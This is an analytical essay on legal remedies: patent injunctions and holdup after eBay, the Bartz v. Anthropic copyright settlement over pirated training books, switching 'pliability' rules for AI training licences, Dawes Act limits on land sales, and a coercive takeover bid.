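If the manufacturer negotiates before it designs the doorbell, it will pay at most $1 a unit for this patent, because it could use the unpatented method instead. If the two sides split the $1 gain evenly, the patent's owner gets 50 cents a unit.

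Now suppose the manufacturer learns of the patent only after production has begun. With the factory tooled and the software working, changing the battery system would cost $50 for each unit still to be sold. If the owner has an injunction, the manufacturer must buy a licence, redesign the doorbell or stop selling it. It will pay up to $51 per unit to avoid a redesign that costs $50 and loses the $1 benefit. An even split now puts the licence price at $25.50, 51 times the earlier price. The invention is no more useful than before, and nearly all of the increase comes from money the manufacturer has already committed.

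The other 99 patents make this worse. If each doorbell brings in $60 more than it costs to make, two such licences take $51 of that, leaving $9 to pay the other 98 patent owners and recover the cost of developing the product. A manufacturer that foresaw this might never make the doorbell.

Atlantic Cement's neighbours would have had a similar advantage over a $45 million plant, but Atlantic could see the farms before it built. A manufacturer can infringe a patent without copying anything or having heard of the owner, and even a careful search may not settle whether a patent's wording covers its product. Smith's defence of property rules relied on boundaries that strangers can easily recognise, so it fits a field much better than it fits many software patents.

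A weak patent can also command a high price. Patent owners won only 26 per cent of the cases filed in 2008 and 2009 that went to judgment. Discounting a $25.50 settlement for those odds gives about $6.60, which is still far more than the feature is worth.

Some scholars doubt that holdup is common. Manufacturers can look for patents and negotiate early, and they would have less reason to do so if courts always gave them a fair price later. A licensing company also earns nothing from a product that leaves the market, so it can't insist on $25.50 as though it didn't care whether that happened. Seaman cites a study by Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine that found no evidence of holdup over the patents needed for industry standards, where the theory predicts some of the worst holdup. The finding counts against the claim that holdup is crippling whole industries, but a particular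 company may still have to pay.

The BlackBerry dispute shows how hard it is to recognise holdup. NTP, a company that held patents on wireless email and made no products, sued Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. In 2002 a jury awarded NTP about $23 million, which the judge later raised to about $54 million. He also granted an injunction but suspended it during the appeal. By early 2006 Research In Motion had nearly exhausted its appeals, and the Patent Office had begun rejecting NTP's patents. Research In Motion could have waited for the Patent Office to finish, but the judge might have shut down its American service in the meantime. In March it paid $612.5 million to settle, ten weeks before the Supreme Court decided *eBay*.

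The settlement was more than eleven times the judgment. Some of the increase would have been due under any rule, because the settlement also covered later sales and the BlackBerry had become far more popular since the trial. Nobody can tell from the total how much Research In Motion paid for the invention and how much it paid to avoid a shutdown.

### When infringers refuse to negotiate

Patent owners have the opposite complaint. If a court will only order a royalty, an infringer may as well ignore the owner's letters and see whether a lawsuit follows. Akhlaghi (2026), in *Why Collision v. Samsung Is Actually A Win For Patent Owners*, asks why anyone would buy a licence when the worst outcome is a bill years later. People who share this view often call the practice holdout by infringers, or "efficient infringement".

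If a phone maker expects to sell 60 million phones with the $1 feature, a licence at 50 cents a phone costs it $30 million. Suppose the patent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a trial, and defending a lawsuit costs $5 million, roughly the median for disputes of this size. If the owner is certain to sue, refusing to pay costs the phone maker $32 million on average, so it should buy the licence. But the owner must also find about $5 million for lawyers. If only half of such owners can, refusing costs $16 million on average, and the phone maker does better by waiting.

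So the complaint is strongest where the owner can't afford to sue. An injunction does not directly help such an owner, though the hope of a much larger settlement may persuade lawyers or investors to pay for the case.

Higher damages could have the same effect without threatening to take the phone off the market. American judges may already award up to three times the loss when the infringement was wilful. If the phone maker expected triple damages, refusing would cost it $43 million on average, so it would buy the licence. This resembles Calabresi and Melamed's "kicker" for thieves. But an engineer who has read a patent looks more like a wilful infringer than one who hasn't, so the rule can discourage companies from looking for patents.

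Akhlaghi argues that even a 10 per cent chance of a sales ban gives an infringer more reason to negotiate than the certainty of paying damages in three years. He is right on the doorbell figures, since the manufacturer would pay up to $5.10 a unit to avoid a 10 per cent risk of having to redesign. But that is five times what the feature is worth, so a threat large enough to make infringers negotiate can also let the patent holder overcharge them.

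### Who still gets an injunction

Seaman collected 218 decisions, dated May 2006 to December 2013, in which a patent owner had won and asked for a permanent injunction that the infringer opposed.

| Patent owner | Decisions | Injunctions granted |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | 218 | 72.5% |
| Licensing companies | 25 | 16% |
| Everyone else | 193 | 80% |
| Competes with the infringer | 179 | 84% |
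| Doesn't compete with the infringer | 39 | 21% |

Most patent owners still get injunctions, as Roberts expected, and courts have largely followed Kennedy's reasoning in deciding which owners don't. Most of the four licensing companies that won injunctions had at some point tried to sell their own products. One of the four, i4i, persuaded the court that a feature of Microsoft Word had made its software obsolete. Seaman concludes that judges have in effect adopted a rule against injunctions for owners who don't compete with the infringer, although the Supreme Court had told them not to use such categories.

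Results also differed by industry. Judges granted 92 per cent of requests over drugs and 53 per cent over software. In medical devices, they turned down nearly a third of the owners who were suing a direct competitor, often because doctors and patients relied on the infringing device. IPBiz's *The unintended consequences of eBay* (2017) reports another count, with a similar rate for software (50 per cent) and a lower one for medical devices (46 per cent).

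These rates cover only patent owners who got far enough in a suit to request an injunction. Licensing companies account for 12 per cent of Seaman's decisions but may have filed almost half of all patent suits. Many of them lost or settled, and others presumably saw no point in asking.

The fall in requests may matter more than the fall in the success rate. Seaman cites research by Kirti Gupta and Jay Kesan that found motions for a permanent injunction in 3.3 per cent of patent cases in 2000 and 0.6 per cent in 2012. *Cotton, Coons Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Restore Injunctive Relief*, from Senator Cotton's office, promotes a bill to undo *eBay* and cites a study in which requests by owners who license their patents fell by 85 per cent and grants by 90 per cent. If those owners had once made 100 requests and won 95, they would now make 15 and win nine or ten. They would receive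 90 per cent fewer injunctions, but their success rate would fall only to about 63 per cent.

### Was it *eBay*?

Acri, in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, examined motions in cases filed between 2000 and 2023 and attributes a significant fall in both requests and grants to the ruling. But other legal changes in those years made it harder for patent owners to win, and an owner who loses can't ask for a permanent injunction. In 2007 the Supreme Court made it easier to reject an invention as obvious, and in 2014 it cast doubt on the validity of many software patents. From 2012 an infringer could challenge a patent before the Patent Office more cheaply than in court.

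Even the number of cases is misleading. Until 2011, a patent owner could often sue 20 unrelated companies in one lawsuit. Congress then required separate suits in most such disputes, so one case could become 20. The percentage of cases in which owners requested an injunction would have dropped even if they had asked as often as before.

Seaman's comparison is less open to this objection, because every patent owner in it had already won. A new test for obviousness is unlikely to explain why judges granted injunctions to 84 per cent of owners who competed with the infringer but only 21 per cent of other owners, and the judges relied on *eBay* in their written reasons. This is good evidence that the ruling changed who gets an injunction after a trial.

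The ruling's effect on the rest of the economy is much less certain. In "Roadblock to Innovation" (2021), the economist Filippo Mezzanotti compared companies by how much patent litigation there had been in their fields before 2006. After the ruling, innovation increased more at companies in the more litigated fields, which suggests that the threat of injunctions had hurt them more than their own ability to threaten others had helped them. But the 2007 ruling on obviousness probably mattered most in many of the same fields, so it could explain some of the difference. There is even less evidence on licence prices, because companies usually keep the terms secret.

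Patent owners can also seek an order from the International Trade Commission, which can stop infringing goods at the border and does not apply the four-factor test. An owner who can't get a court injunction against a phone may therefore still be able to block its import.

### Attempts to bring injunctions back

Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton introduced the RESTORE Patent Rights Act in July 2024 and again in February 2025. The bill is one sentence long, according to IPWatchdog's *Coons, Cotton Reintroduce RESTORE Act on Injunctive Relief* (2025), and would give an owner who has won a final judgment a rebuttable presumption in favour of a permanent injunction. The infringer would then have to show why the court should refuse one. This presumption is weaker than the old practice, at least on paper, and Milwaukee could still have kept its sewage plant under it. It would help owners most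 where neither side has much evidence about irreparable harm. The bill was still in committee in both chambers on 12 August 2026, according to IPO (2026), an association of patent owners.

The Justice Department and the Patent Office have meanwhile been trying to persuade judges, filing a statement in June 2025 in a Texas case between Radian Memory Systems and Samsung. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that they asked the court to give more weight to the difficulty of calculating damages, even when the patent owner makes no products. Radian then withdrew its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have applied during the case.

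The DOJ and USPTO tried again in February 2026, before the same judge, in *Collision v. Samsung*. A jury had found that Samsung wilfully infringed four of Collision's signal-processing patents and had awarded $445.5 million. Collision also wanted an injunction. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ and USPTO File Statement Backing Injunctions for NPEs* (2026), Samsung replied that a royalty could fully compensate a company that had always expected to license its patents for one. The agencies answered that such owners can sometimes suffer irreparable harm, though they formally took neither side.

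Samsung's argument is persuasive where an owner will license anyone at a standard rate. It is weaker where an owner hoped to sell one manufacturer exclusive use of an invention, because nobody will pay for exclusivity if a court lets a competitor use the invention too. The argument about calculating damages is also harder to make once a jury has produced a figure, although a jury can choose a figure without knowing the actual loss.

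Collision went further than the government. According to *Intitled to Tie Him Up* (Crouch, 2026), it argued that a 2025 Supreme Court decision requires judges to follow the practice of England's eighteenth-century Court of Chancery, and that this court treated continuing infringement as irreparable harm. Crouch thinks accepting this argument would effectively reverse two decades of precedent. Kennedy's answer to Roberts applies here too, because eighteenth-century judges did not have to consider a phone that contained thousands of patented inventions.

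Judge Rodney Gilstrap refused the injunction in May 2026. According to Akhlaghi, he accepted that a licensing company could in principle get one, but found that Collision had not shown the balance of hardships and the public interest to be in its favour. Collision appealed. *Michel, Startups Back Injunction Bid In Samsung Patent Case* (Davis, 2026) lists a former chief judge of the Federal Circuit, patent law professors and a group of start-ups among Collision's supporters. Large technology companies backed Samsung in September, as did CCIA (2026), one of their trade associations.

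Other recent appeals don't suggest that the Federal Circuit is about to abandon *eBay*. In August 2026 it set aside a preliminary injunction over a cover for electrical sockets, partly because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm. A&O Shearman's *Federal Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Over Claim Construction Errors* (2026) reads the decision as confirming that no such presumption survives, even at that early stage. A month earlier, in a dispute over insulated truck doors, the court wanted proof that the infringement caused the patent owner's price cuts (National Law Review, *Preliminary Injunction?*). Still, *Patent Injunctions on Appeal* (Holte and Seaman, 2017) found that the Federal Circuit upheld decisions granting injunctions more often than decisions refusing them, so Collision's chances may be better than these two cases suggest.

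Europe has kept closer to the old American rule. German courts normally grant an injunction once they find infringement, often before a separate court has decided whether the patent is valid. A 2021 amendment lets them order payment instead when an injunction would cause disproportionate hardship, but they have rarely done so. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and covers many EU members, may also refuse injunctions, but it generally granted them in its early years. An owner with patents in both the United States and Germany can therefore be refused an injunction in Texas, win one in Munich, and use the German order to negotiate a worldwide licence.

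### Can courts price a patent?

A long dispute over Toyota's hybrid cars suggests that courts find it difficult to set a royalty for future use of a patent. A jury had valued the use of a patent owned by Paice at about $25 a car. The judge refused an injunction and set an ongoing royalty at the same rate. In 2007 the Federal Circuit sent the case back because he hadn't explained the figure. In 2009 the judge raised it to about $98, reasoning that Toyota was in a weaker bargaining position now that it had lost the case.

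The same judge had therefore set two prices for the same patent, one almost four times the other. If either was right, the other was wrong by a factor of almost four. A court that made an error of that size in the doorbell example would charge $2 for a licence that should cost 50 cents, while bargaining under an injunction might produce a price of $25.50. Krier and Schwab were right that courts value things badly, but under holdup the negotiated price can be worse.

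A court is also less likely to overlook part of a licensing company's loss than a homeowner's at Fort Trumbull, because the company wants only money from its patent. If it has already sold licences, a judge can use those prices. A manufacturer's loss of customers to an infringer is harder to measure, since some of them would have left anyway and others may never come back. Judges have thus mostly kept the property rule where the loss is hardest to price, which is sensible even if the categories are cruder than the Supreme Court wanted. Inventors and universities that were still looking for a partner when the infringement began probably fare worst under this approach.

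Courts can also grant an injunction but delay its effect. When i4i won its case, the Federal Circuit gave Microsoft five months to comply, and Microsoft removed the feature from Word. Suppose the doorbell's manufacturer could replace the battery system for $2 a unit in next year's model, rather than $50 a unit in a hurry. If the injunction took effect in a year, the manufacturer would pay at most $3 a unit for a licence after that date, not $51. The patent owner could still refuse to license, but most of the holdup would disappear.

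Judge Jasen wanted to give Atlantic Cement 18 months for much the same reason, but nobody knew whether a cleaner method would exist by then. A delay helps only if the defendant has an alternative to switch to. A phone has to use the same radio standard as the network, so if the standard requires a patented method, the phone's maker can't design around the patent no matter how long the court delays the injunction.

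## Bartz v. Anthropic: books copied to train AI

A patent owner who wins in court can ask the judge to stop future infringement. But when the American authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the AI company Anthropic in August 2024, the downloads they complained about were already two or three years old, so an injunction could not have prevented them.

These facts come from Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Anthropic wanted books to train the language models behind its Claude service, because customers expected Claude to write well. It could have bought them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In June 2021 one of the founders downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. A year later the company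 downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site, the Pirate Library Mirror. It planned to keep all the copies forever, even those it never used for training.

In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way of getting books. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. The company instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

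### What the judge allowed

American copyright law normally requires the owner's consent to copying, but the fair use doctrine lets people copy for some purposes without permission or payment. In June 2025 Alsup held that it was fair use to train Claude on the authors' books and to scan the printed copies Anthropic had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library. As Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out, he didn't decide whether a company may download a pirated book solely to train on it, because Anthropic had also kept its copies for other purposes.

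Under this ruling, authors have no veto over training and no right to be paid for it. Anthropic could buy a used novel for a few dollars, none of which would reach the author, and train on a scan of it. The authors' entitlement covered only the pirated copies, and a trial scheduled for December 2025 was to determine how much Anthropic owed for those.

### What the settlement covered

The two sides settled before trial. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 for each book on an agreed list. The final list had 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million files. Publishers Weekly explains that many of the files were duplicates or not books, and many titles had never been registered with the Copyright Office.

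In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed works, including for training, up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims about later conduct and about what Claude writes. By its express terms, the agreement is not a licence to train on anything.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two sites and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. It did not have to destroy its models. Anthropic stated that it had not used either collection to train any commercially released model, although Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of both.

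Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports two appeals over lawyers' fees and one by a class member who objected to the settlement itself. Payments began in late November despite the appeals. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan said she had received the first instalment. That instalment was about 70 per cent of the total, or roughly $2,200 a work, and the rest should arrive in early 2027. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force usually split the money equally with their publisher, so many will receive about $1,560 a book in total.

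### A price or a penalty?

Copyright is supposed to be protected by a property rule, but Anthropic took the books without asking and paid for them afterwards. We can test whether that payment was simply a price by comparing the $3,000 per book with what Anthropic might otherwise have paid for a book.

American courts can award a copyright owner statutory damages, which fall within limits set by law and require no proof of loss. They start at $750 a work for ordinary infringement and can reach $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. Figures for licence fees are harder to find. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a title for three years of training, split equally between author and publisher. The $20 in the table is a guess at the cost of buying and scanning a used book.

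| | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning a used copy | $20 | $9.6 million |
| Lowest ordinary statutory damages | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Highest statutory damages | $150,000 | $72 billion |

The settlement paid less per book than the HarperCollins licence, which authors could also refuse. But HarperCollins offered the licence only for selected titles, and did so before Alsup ruled that training needs no licence. A company that expects to win on that point has little reason to pay $5,000 for permission.

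Anthropic paid $3,000 a book, around 150 times what it would have cost to buy and scan the same books. A company that had foreseen that payment would have bought them. The payment therefore resembles the price of a licence less than it does the "kicker" that Calabresi and Melamed would add to what a thief must pay.

It might not have foreseen it, though, or might not have cared. In June 2021 Anthropic was less than six months old. A start-up that fails will never pay damages on this scale, so if it gives itself a one in ten chance of success, a future bill of $1.5 billion looks more like $150 million. If it succeeds, it can afford the full amount. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026, according to Infobae, more than sixty times the settlement. (We can't tell how much of that success it owes to the pirated books. By its own account, they contributed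 nothing directly to the models it sold.)

Statutory damages also generally depended on registering the book in time. An owner who hadn't done so could still sue, but if the provable loss is one sale, few people will hire a lawyer to recover it, just as few landowners would sue a trespasser for $1.

### Who had a choice, and when

Anthropic took the books in 2021 and 2022. The owners got to choose in the winter of 2025–26, when they could claim the money, object, or opt out and bring their own lawsuits. By then, their lawyers and Anthropic had agreed on the price, so individual authors did not set it. Under an ordinary liability rule, an official would have set it.

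The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works on the settlement list. Judge Martínez-Olguín took this as overwhelming support. She rejected complaints that $3,000 was too little, because the owners might have lost at trial or waited years for appeals. The figures suggest that most owners preferred $3,000 to a lawsuit, but they don't show that those owners would have sold in 2021, when they could have refused and kept their books out of the library.

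If nobody with rights in a book responded, the owners received no payment and still lost the right to sue over the past copying, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. AAP, the American publishers' association, later reported that claims had been filed for 92.77 per cent of the works. That leaves about 35,000 unclaimed, including some whose owners had opted out.

Some of those who left want a property rule for training. The novelists Tobias Wolff and Chang-rae Lee sued in May 2026, according to Infobae's *Escritores de Stanford demandaron a Anthropic por usar sus libros pirateados* (2026). They want $150,000 per work and a permanent order barring Anthropic from training on their books. Alsup's view of fair use doesn't bind other judges, so the novelists may get further than he would have allowed.

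Paul Goldstein, a Stanford copyright scholar and a member of the class, told the university's newspaper that a company could not in practice license millions of books for training. The settlement suggests that finding the owners was affordable, at least for registered books and with the help of more than 170 publishers. The administrator sent notices that apparently reached owners connected with 99.5 per cent of the listed works, and expected the whole job to cost about $15 million, or $31 a work. Getting half a million owners to agree on terms would have cost more, but Anthropic hardly tried, since Turvey gave up after an email or two.

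### Why Google's settlement failed

Authors had brought a similar class action against Google in 2005, soon after it began scanning library books. In 2008 Google agreed to pay $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. The agreement also let Google sell complete copies of out-of-print books and share the revenue with the copyright owners, unless an owner objected.

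Judge Denny Chin rejected a revised settlement in March 2011, by which time Google had scanned more than 12 million books. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in the future without their owners' permission. Google could have sold the books of an author who had never heard of the case because the author had not objected. Chin thought many of the objections would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who opted in.

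Anthropic's settlement also binds people who stay silent, but they lose much less. An owner who missed the deadline lost the right to sue over past copying, while under Google's settlement she would have lost control over future sales until she noticed and objected. A class action can reasonably set a price for past use. If it also sets one for future use, a few lawyers and a judge have in effect turned everyone's property rule into a liability rule, which is normally a job for a legislature.

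Authors might still have done better with Google's deal, because in 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning and extracts were fair use. An appeals court agreed, and the copyright owners received nothing for them.

### Rules that switch

Abraham Bell and Gideon Parchomovsky called protection that changes in this way a "pliability rule" in their paper "Pliability Rules" (2002). Such a rule protects an entitlement in one way while some condition holds and in another way once that condition changes.

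The basic version begins as a property rule and becomes a liability rule, as the protection of Putnam's dock did when the storm came. Another version first lets people take and pay, then later requires consent. The price can fall to zero, as when a copyright expires and anyone may copy the book. Sometimes ownership changes hands, as under adverse possession. The law can also apply different protection to different users or uses at the same time.

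Bell and Parchomovsky's complaint about the 1972 scheme was that it makes lawmakers choose one rule for good, although circumstances change. A writer may need a veto while she is looking for a publisher. Fifty years after her death, when the copyright still has twenty years to run and nobody can trace her heirs, the same veto may keep the book out of print. A fixed rule must either weaken her position at the start or leave everyone else stuck later on. (Patent courts after *eBay* do something similar, with the owner's business as the condition.)

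Three designs show how much depends on the condition, or trigger.

| | What changes the protection | Who controls it | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for recorded songs | The first authorised release of a recording | The song's owner | A panel of royalty judges |
| EU exception for text and data mining | The owner's reservation of rights | The owner | Nobody before the reservation; the owner afterwards |
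| India's proposed AI licence | A developer's decision to train on a work it can lawfully access | The developer | A committee appointed by the government |

### The song licence

Congress first gave American songwriters control over mechanical recordings in 1909, but limited that control because it feared that the Aeolian Company, a player-piano maker, would buy exclusive rights to most popular songs. A songwriter can decide whether anyone records a song. After the first authorised recording comes out, anyone else may make their own version for a fixed fee, as long as they don't change the song's basic melody or character.

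The songwriter controls this trigger completely. A leaked recording doesn't count, so a singer can't create the right to copy by breaking the rules. The weakness is the price, which Congress set at two cents a copy and left there until 1978, though prices in general had risen roughly sevenfold by then. Royalty judges now set the rate, which was 12 cents in 2023 and has since risen with inflation. Singers can still negotiate a lower fee, but they have no reason to agree to a higher one.

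The trigger would work less well for books. If publishing a book allowed anyone to train on it for a set fee, nearly every author in the *Bartz* class would have lost their veto before AI companies existed, and new authors could keep theirs only by not publishing.

### Europe's opt-out

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive takes the opposite approach. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, without paying, until the owner expressly reserves the right. For works on the open web, the owner should do this in machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't override.

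Any owner can in principle restore the property rule at no cost, but a novelist doesn't control the websites of the shops and newspapers that carry extracts from her book. It is also unclear what counts as machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a notice in ordinary English might qualify, but an appeal court held in 2025 that the notice in that case, posted in 2021, did not.

The opt-out also gives developers a reason to hurry. If a company copies a book in January and the author reserves her rights in February, her reservation covers only later copying, and the model already trained on the book remains in use. The company can't stop an author from opting out, but it can copy her book before she does, and an author who has never heard of AI training won't know to opt out.

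Owners in *Bartz* opted out for fewer than one in 200 works, which suggests that whoever sets the default decides what happens to most works. The case probably overstates the default's effect, because these owners stood to gain $3,000 a book by staying in the settlement, while European owners who take no action receive no payment.

### Licences set by law

In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed to let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Owners would not be able to refuse, but developers would have to pay a royalty. A government-appointed committee would set the royalty as a share of the developer's revenue, and a central body would collect it once the AI system went on sale.

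Charging a share of revenue avoids the need to predict what a model will earn, but someone must still divide the money. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue paid 1 per cent, and ten million books shared it equally, each would receive $10 a year, whether it was a popular textbook or a forgotten pamphlet. Paying according to how much each book had helped the model would be fairer, if that could be measured reliably.

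In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception that would have let developers train AI without permission, so consent remained the rule. Her government did ask a group of experts to look at a paid collective licence as an alternative to voluntary deals. Such a licence would be a liability rule much like India's unless owners could withdraw from it, in which case they would keep their veto and a collecting society would only save them the trouble of negotiating.

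### Triggers that takers can pull

A rule close to the 1972 test would require consent only when asking the owners is practicable, and accept payment when it isn't. But a developer can make asking impracticable by deciding that it needs every book in the world by next year, even if it could have negotiated with a few large publishers for a smaller collection. A court applying the rule would therefore have to ask whether the developer needed so many books, as well as whether it could have contacted all their owners.

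A rule that allows copying when the owner can't be found has a similar flaw, because the person searching benefits if the search fails. Requiring an independent body to confirm the search would help, but would add to the cost of every book.

Switching also makes planning harder for both sides. A publisher can't easily sell exclusive training rights if a legislature may soon let everyone else train for a fee. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model under a free exception, and some owners then opt out. If the law made it retrain without their books, any one of them could demand up to $100 million to stay in, which is the patent holdup problem again. If the law let it keep the model, the opt-out would come too late to keep their books out of it. Applying each opt-out from the next model onwards would be a tolerable compromise if developers replace their models often.

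## Native American allotments and AI buyers: limits on sale

In 1790 Congress made it unlawful to buy land from a Native American tribe except at a public treaty held under federal authority. A tribe that wanted to sell to a settler could not, whatever the price. Congress began to lift that limit in 1887, and by 1934 tribes and their members had lost about two-thirds of the land they held in 1887.

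An inalienability rule restrains owners who want to sell, whereas most of the disputes so far have been about owners who refused. Despite the limit of 1790, tribes lost most of their land by treaty before 1887, often after a defeat or under threat of one. The limit protected them from private swindlers, but it also left the government as their only lawful buyer. If land was worth $1 an acre to a tribe and $5 to settlers, competition among settlers would have pushed the price towards $5, but the government could offer $1.25.

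The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into individual holdings. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* describes parcels of 160, 80 and 40 acres, and a widespread belief that private ownership would "civilise" the people who received them. The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which the family could use it but needed federal approval to sell or lease it. After that, the family became the full owner and could sell to anyone, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

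According to a history excerpted by Perlego, many supporters of the policy hoped to protect Native Americans from losing more land, while many others hoped to speed up the loss.

### Where 90 million acres went

Tribes and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. (An encyclopedia entry, *Dawes General Allotment Act*, gives 52 million for 1934.) Most of the lost land was never sold by an individual Native owner.

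Officials gave each family a parcel and declared the rest of the reservation surplus. On a reservation of 100,000 acres with 300 families, parcels of 160 acres would take up 48,000 acres and leave 52,000 for outsiders. HowStuffWorks puts the surplus across the country at 60 million acres, which would be two-thirds of all the land tribes lost. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* also attributes most of the loss to surplus land. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation says the surplus included the most productive land on many reservations.

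The law required a tribe to agree before the government could sell its surplus land, but the government pressed tribes to accept allotment, and in 1903 the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could dispose of tribal land without their agreement. Tribes received payment for some of the land. This was closer to eminent domain than to a sale, except that the government kept the proceeds in its own account, to spend on the tribes' education and "civilization".

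Individual owners lost the other 30 million acres or so. Some sold willingly, some were cheated by swindlers, and some lost their land because of unpaid tax. According to Project 1492, a 1906 amendment let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner competent and end the trust early, which made the land taxable. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about history, adds that officials did not always tell the owner, so unpaid tax built up until the land had to be sold. Ptak's essay is weak evidence for such a serious charge, and it is unclear how many acres were lost in each way.

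Even willing sellers often had few alternatives. Most of the allotted land was unsuitable for farming, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, and the government often spent no more than $10 a person each year on equipment. A family with 160 dry acres and no plough might reasonably choose to sell.

Allotment is therefore weaker evidence against free sale than it appears from the total, because officials disposed of most of the land. The government that lifted the limit on sale was also arranging the transfer of land to settlers.

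### Why forbid a willing sale?

One reason to limit sales is that they can harm outsiders. Calabresi and Melamed imagine Taney selling his land to Chase, who will pollute the neighbourhood. The neighbours could pay Taney not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise it. The state could instead tax such sales according to the harm they do to the neighbours. But if the harm is so large that no polluter would pay the tax, a ban is cheaper because it avoids the expense of working out the figure.

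Other harms have no price that people would accept as objective. Marshall may be distressed to live in a society where Taney can sell himself into slavery, and no court can put a convincing figure on Marshall's distress. Calabresi and Melamed call such harms "moralisms". They add that a society will not always take them seriously enough to forbid the sale. If it did, it would have to forbid almost every kind of sale, since almost every kind has someone who objects to it.

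People may also want to restrain themselves. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens, and citizens may adopt a bill of rights for a similar reason. A restraint people choose for themselves respects their judgment, unlike paternalism in the usual sense, where someone else decides what is good for them, as adults do when they limit what children may sell. The trust period under the Dawes Act was paternalism, because Congress chose the 25 years and officials later decided which owners were competent.

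Finally, a ban on sale makes some people richer and others poorer. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a ban on selling babies, under which people who could have supplied them cheaply lose income and those who receive one without paying save money. They warn that nobler-sounding reasons may hide a wish to benefit one group. The law of 1790 deserves that suspicion because it gave the government cheaper land in the name of protecting the tribes.

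Two articles published in 1985 differed over how much these reasons justify. Richard Epstein, in "Why Restrain Alienation?", accepted limits on sale mainly as a practical way to prevent harm to outsiders, including the exhaustion of a shared resource, when dealing with the harm directly would be too difficult. Susan Rose-Ackerman, in "Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights", also accepted limits that could help people coordinate, direct a benefit to the people it was meant for, or keep markets away from the duties of citizens in a democracy. She stressed that the law has many options between free sale and no sale, such as restricting who can buy or allowing gifts but not sales.

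Modern law still bars the sale of many things. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (2019) gives human organs, most constitutional rights and entitlements to social benefits as examples.

### The poor owner's complaint

The usual objection to these limits is that they can trap people in poverty. Suppose a family's allotment is worth $800 on the open market. With $100 for a plough and seed, the family could earn an extra $40 a year. A lender would lend the $100 at 10 per cent if the land were security, and the family would be $30 a year better off after interest. But the lender can't seize land that the family can't transfer, so it refuses.

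The rule that would have kept the family from losing its farm to a lender has therefore also prevented it from improving the farm. The harvest might fail, and the family would then be better off without a loan, but it is hard to see why an official should weigh that risk instead of the family.

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely, so this difficulty has lasted. Low-interest public loans would help, and so would letting families sell to other members of the tribe, although they would get a lower price because there would be fewer buyers. In general, a ban on sale gives a poor owner no money and removes one way of raising it, so the ban is easier to defend when the owner can get money another way.

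The objection is strongest when only the seller stands to lose, and weaker when each sale makes other owners worse off without their agreement. For example, a family that sold a parcel in the middle of shared pasture would have made it harder for its neighbors to graze cattle.

### A bad offer that everyone accepts

Sales can leave all the sellers worse off even when each one agrees, knows the facts and acts sensibly. A takeover bid is the clearest example.

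Suppose 100 people each own one $100 share in a company. A bidder offers $105 a share for 51 per cent of the company, on condition that at least 51 people accept. If more than 51 accept, it will buy the same fraction of a share from each. Everyone knows that once the bidder has control, it will make the company buy overpriced supplies from another of its businesses, and that the remaining shares will then be worth $80.

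One shareholder, Ruth, has to decide without knowing what the other 99 will do.

| What the others do | Ruth accepts | Ruth refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 accept, so the bid fails | $100 | $100 |
| Exactly 50 accept, so Ruth decides the outcome | $105 | $100 |
| 51 or more accept, so the bid succeeds anyway | $92.75 to about $104.50 | $80 |

Ruth never does worse by accepting, and she usually does better. The same is true of everyone else, so they all accept. Each sells 51 per cent of a share for $53.55 and keeps 49 per cent, which is now worth $39.20. Each ends up with a total of $92.75, which is $7.25 less than the $100 they started with.

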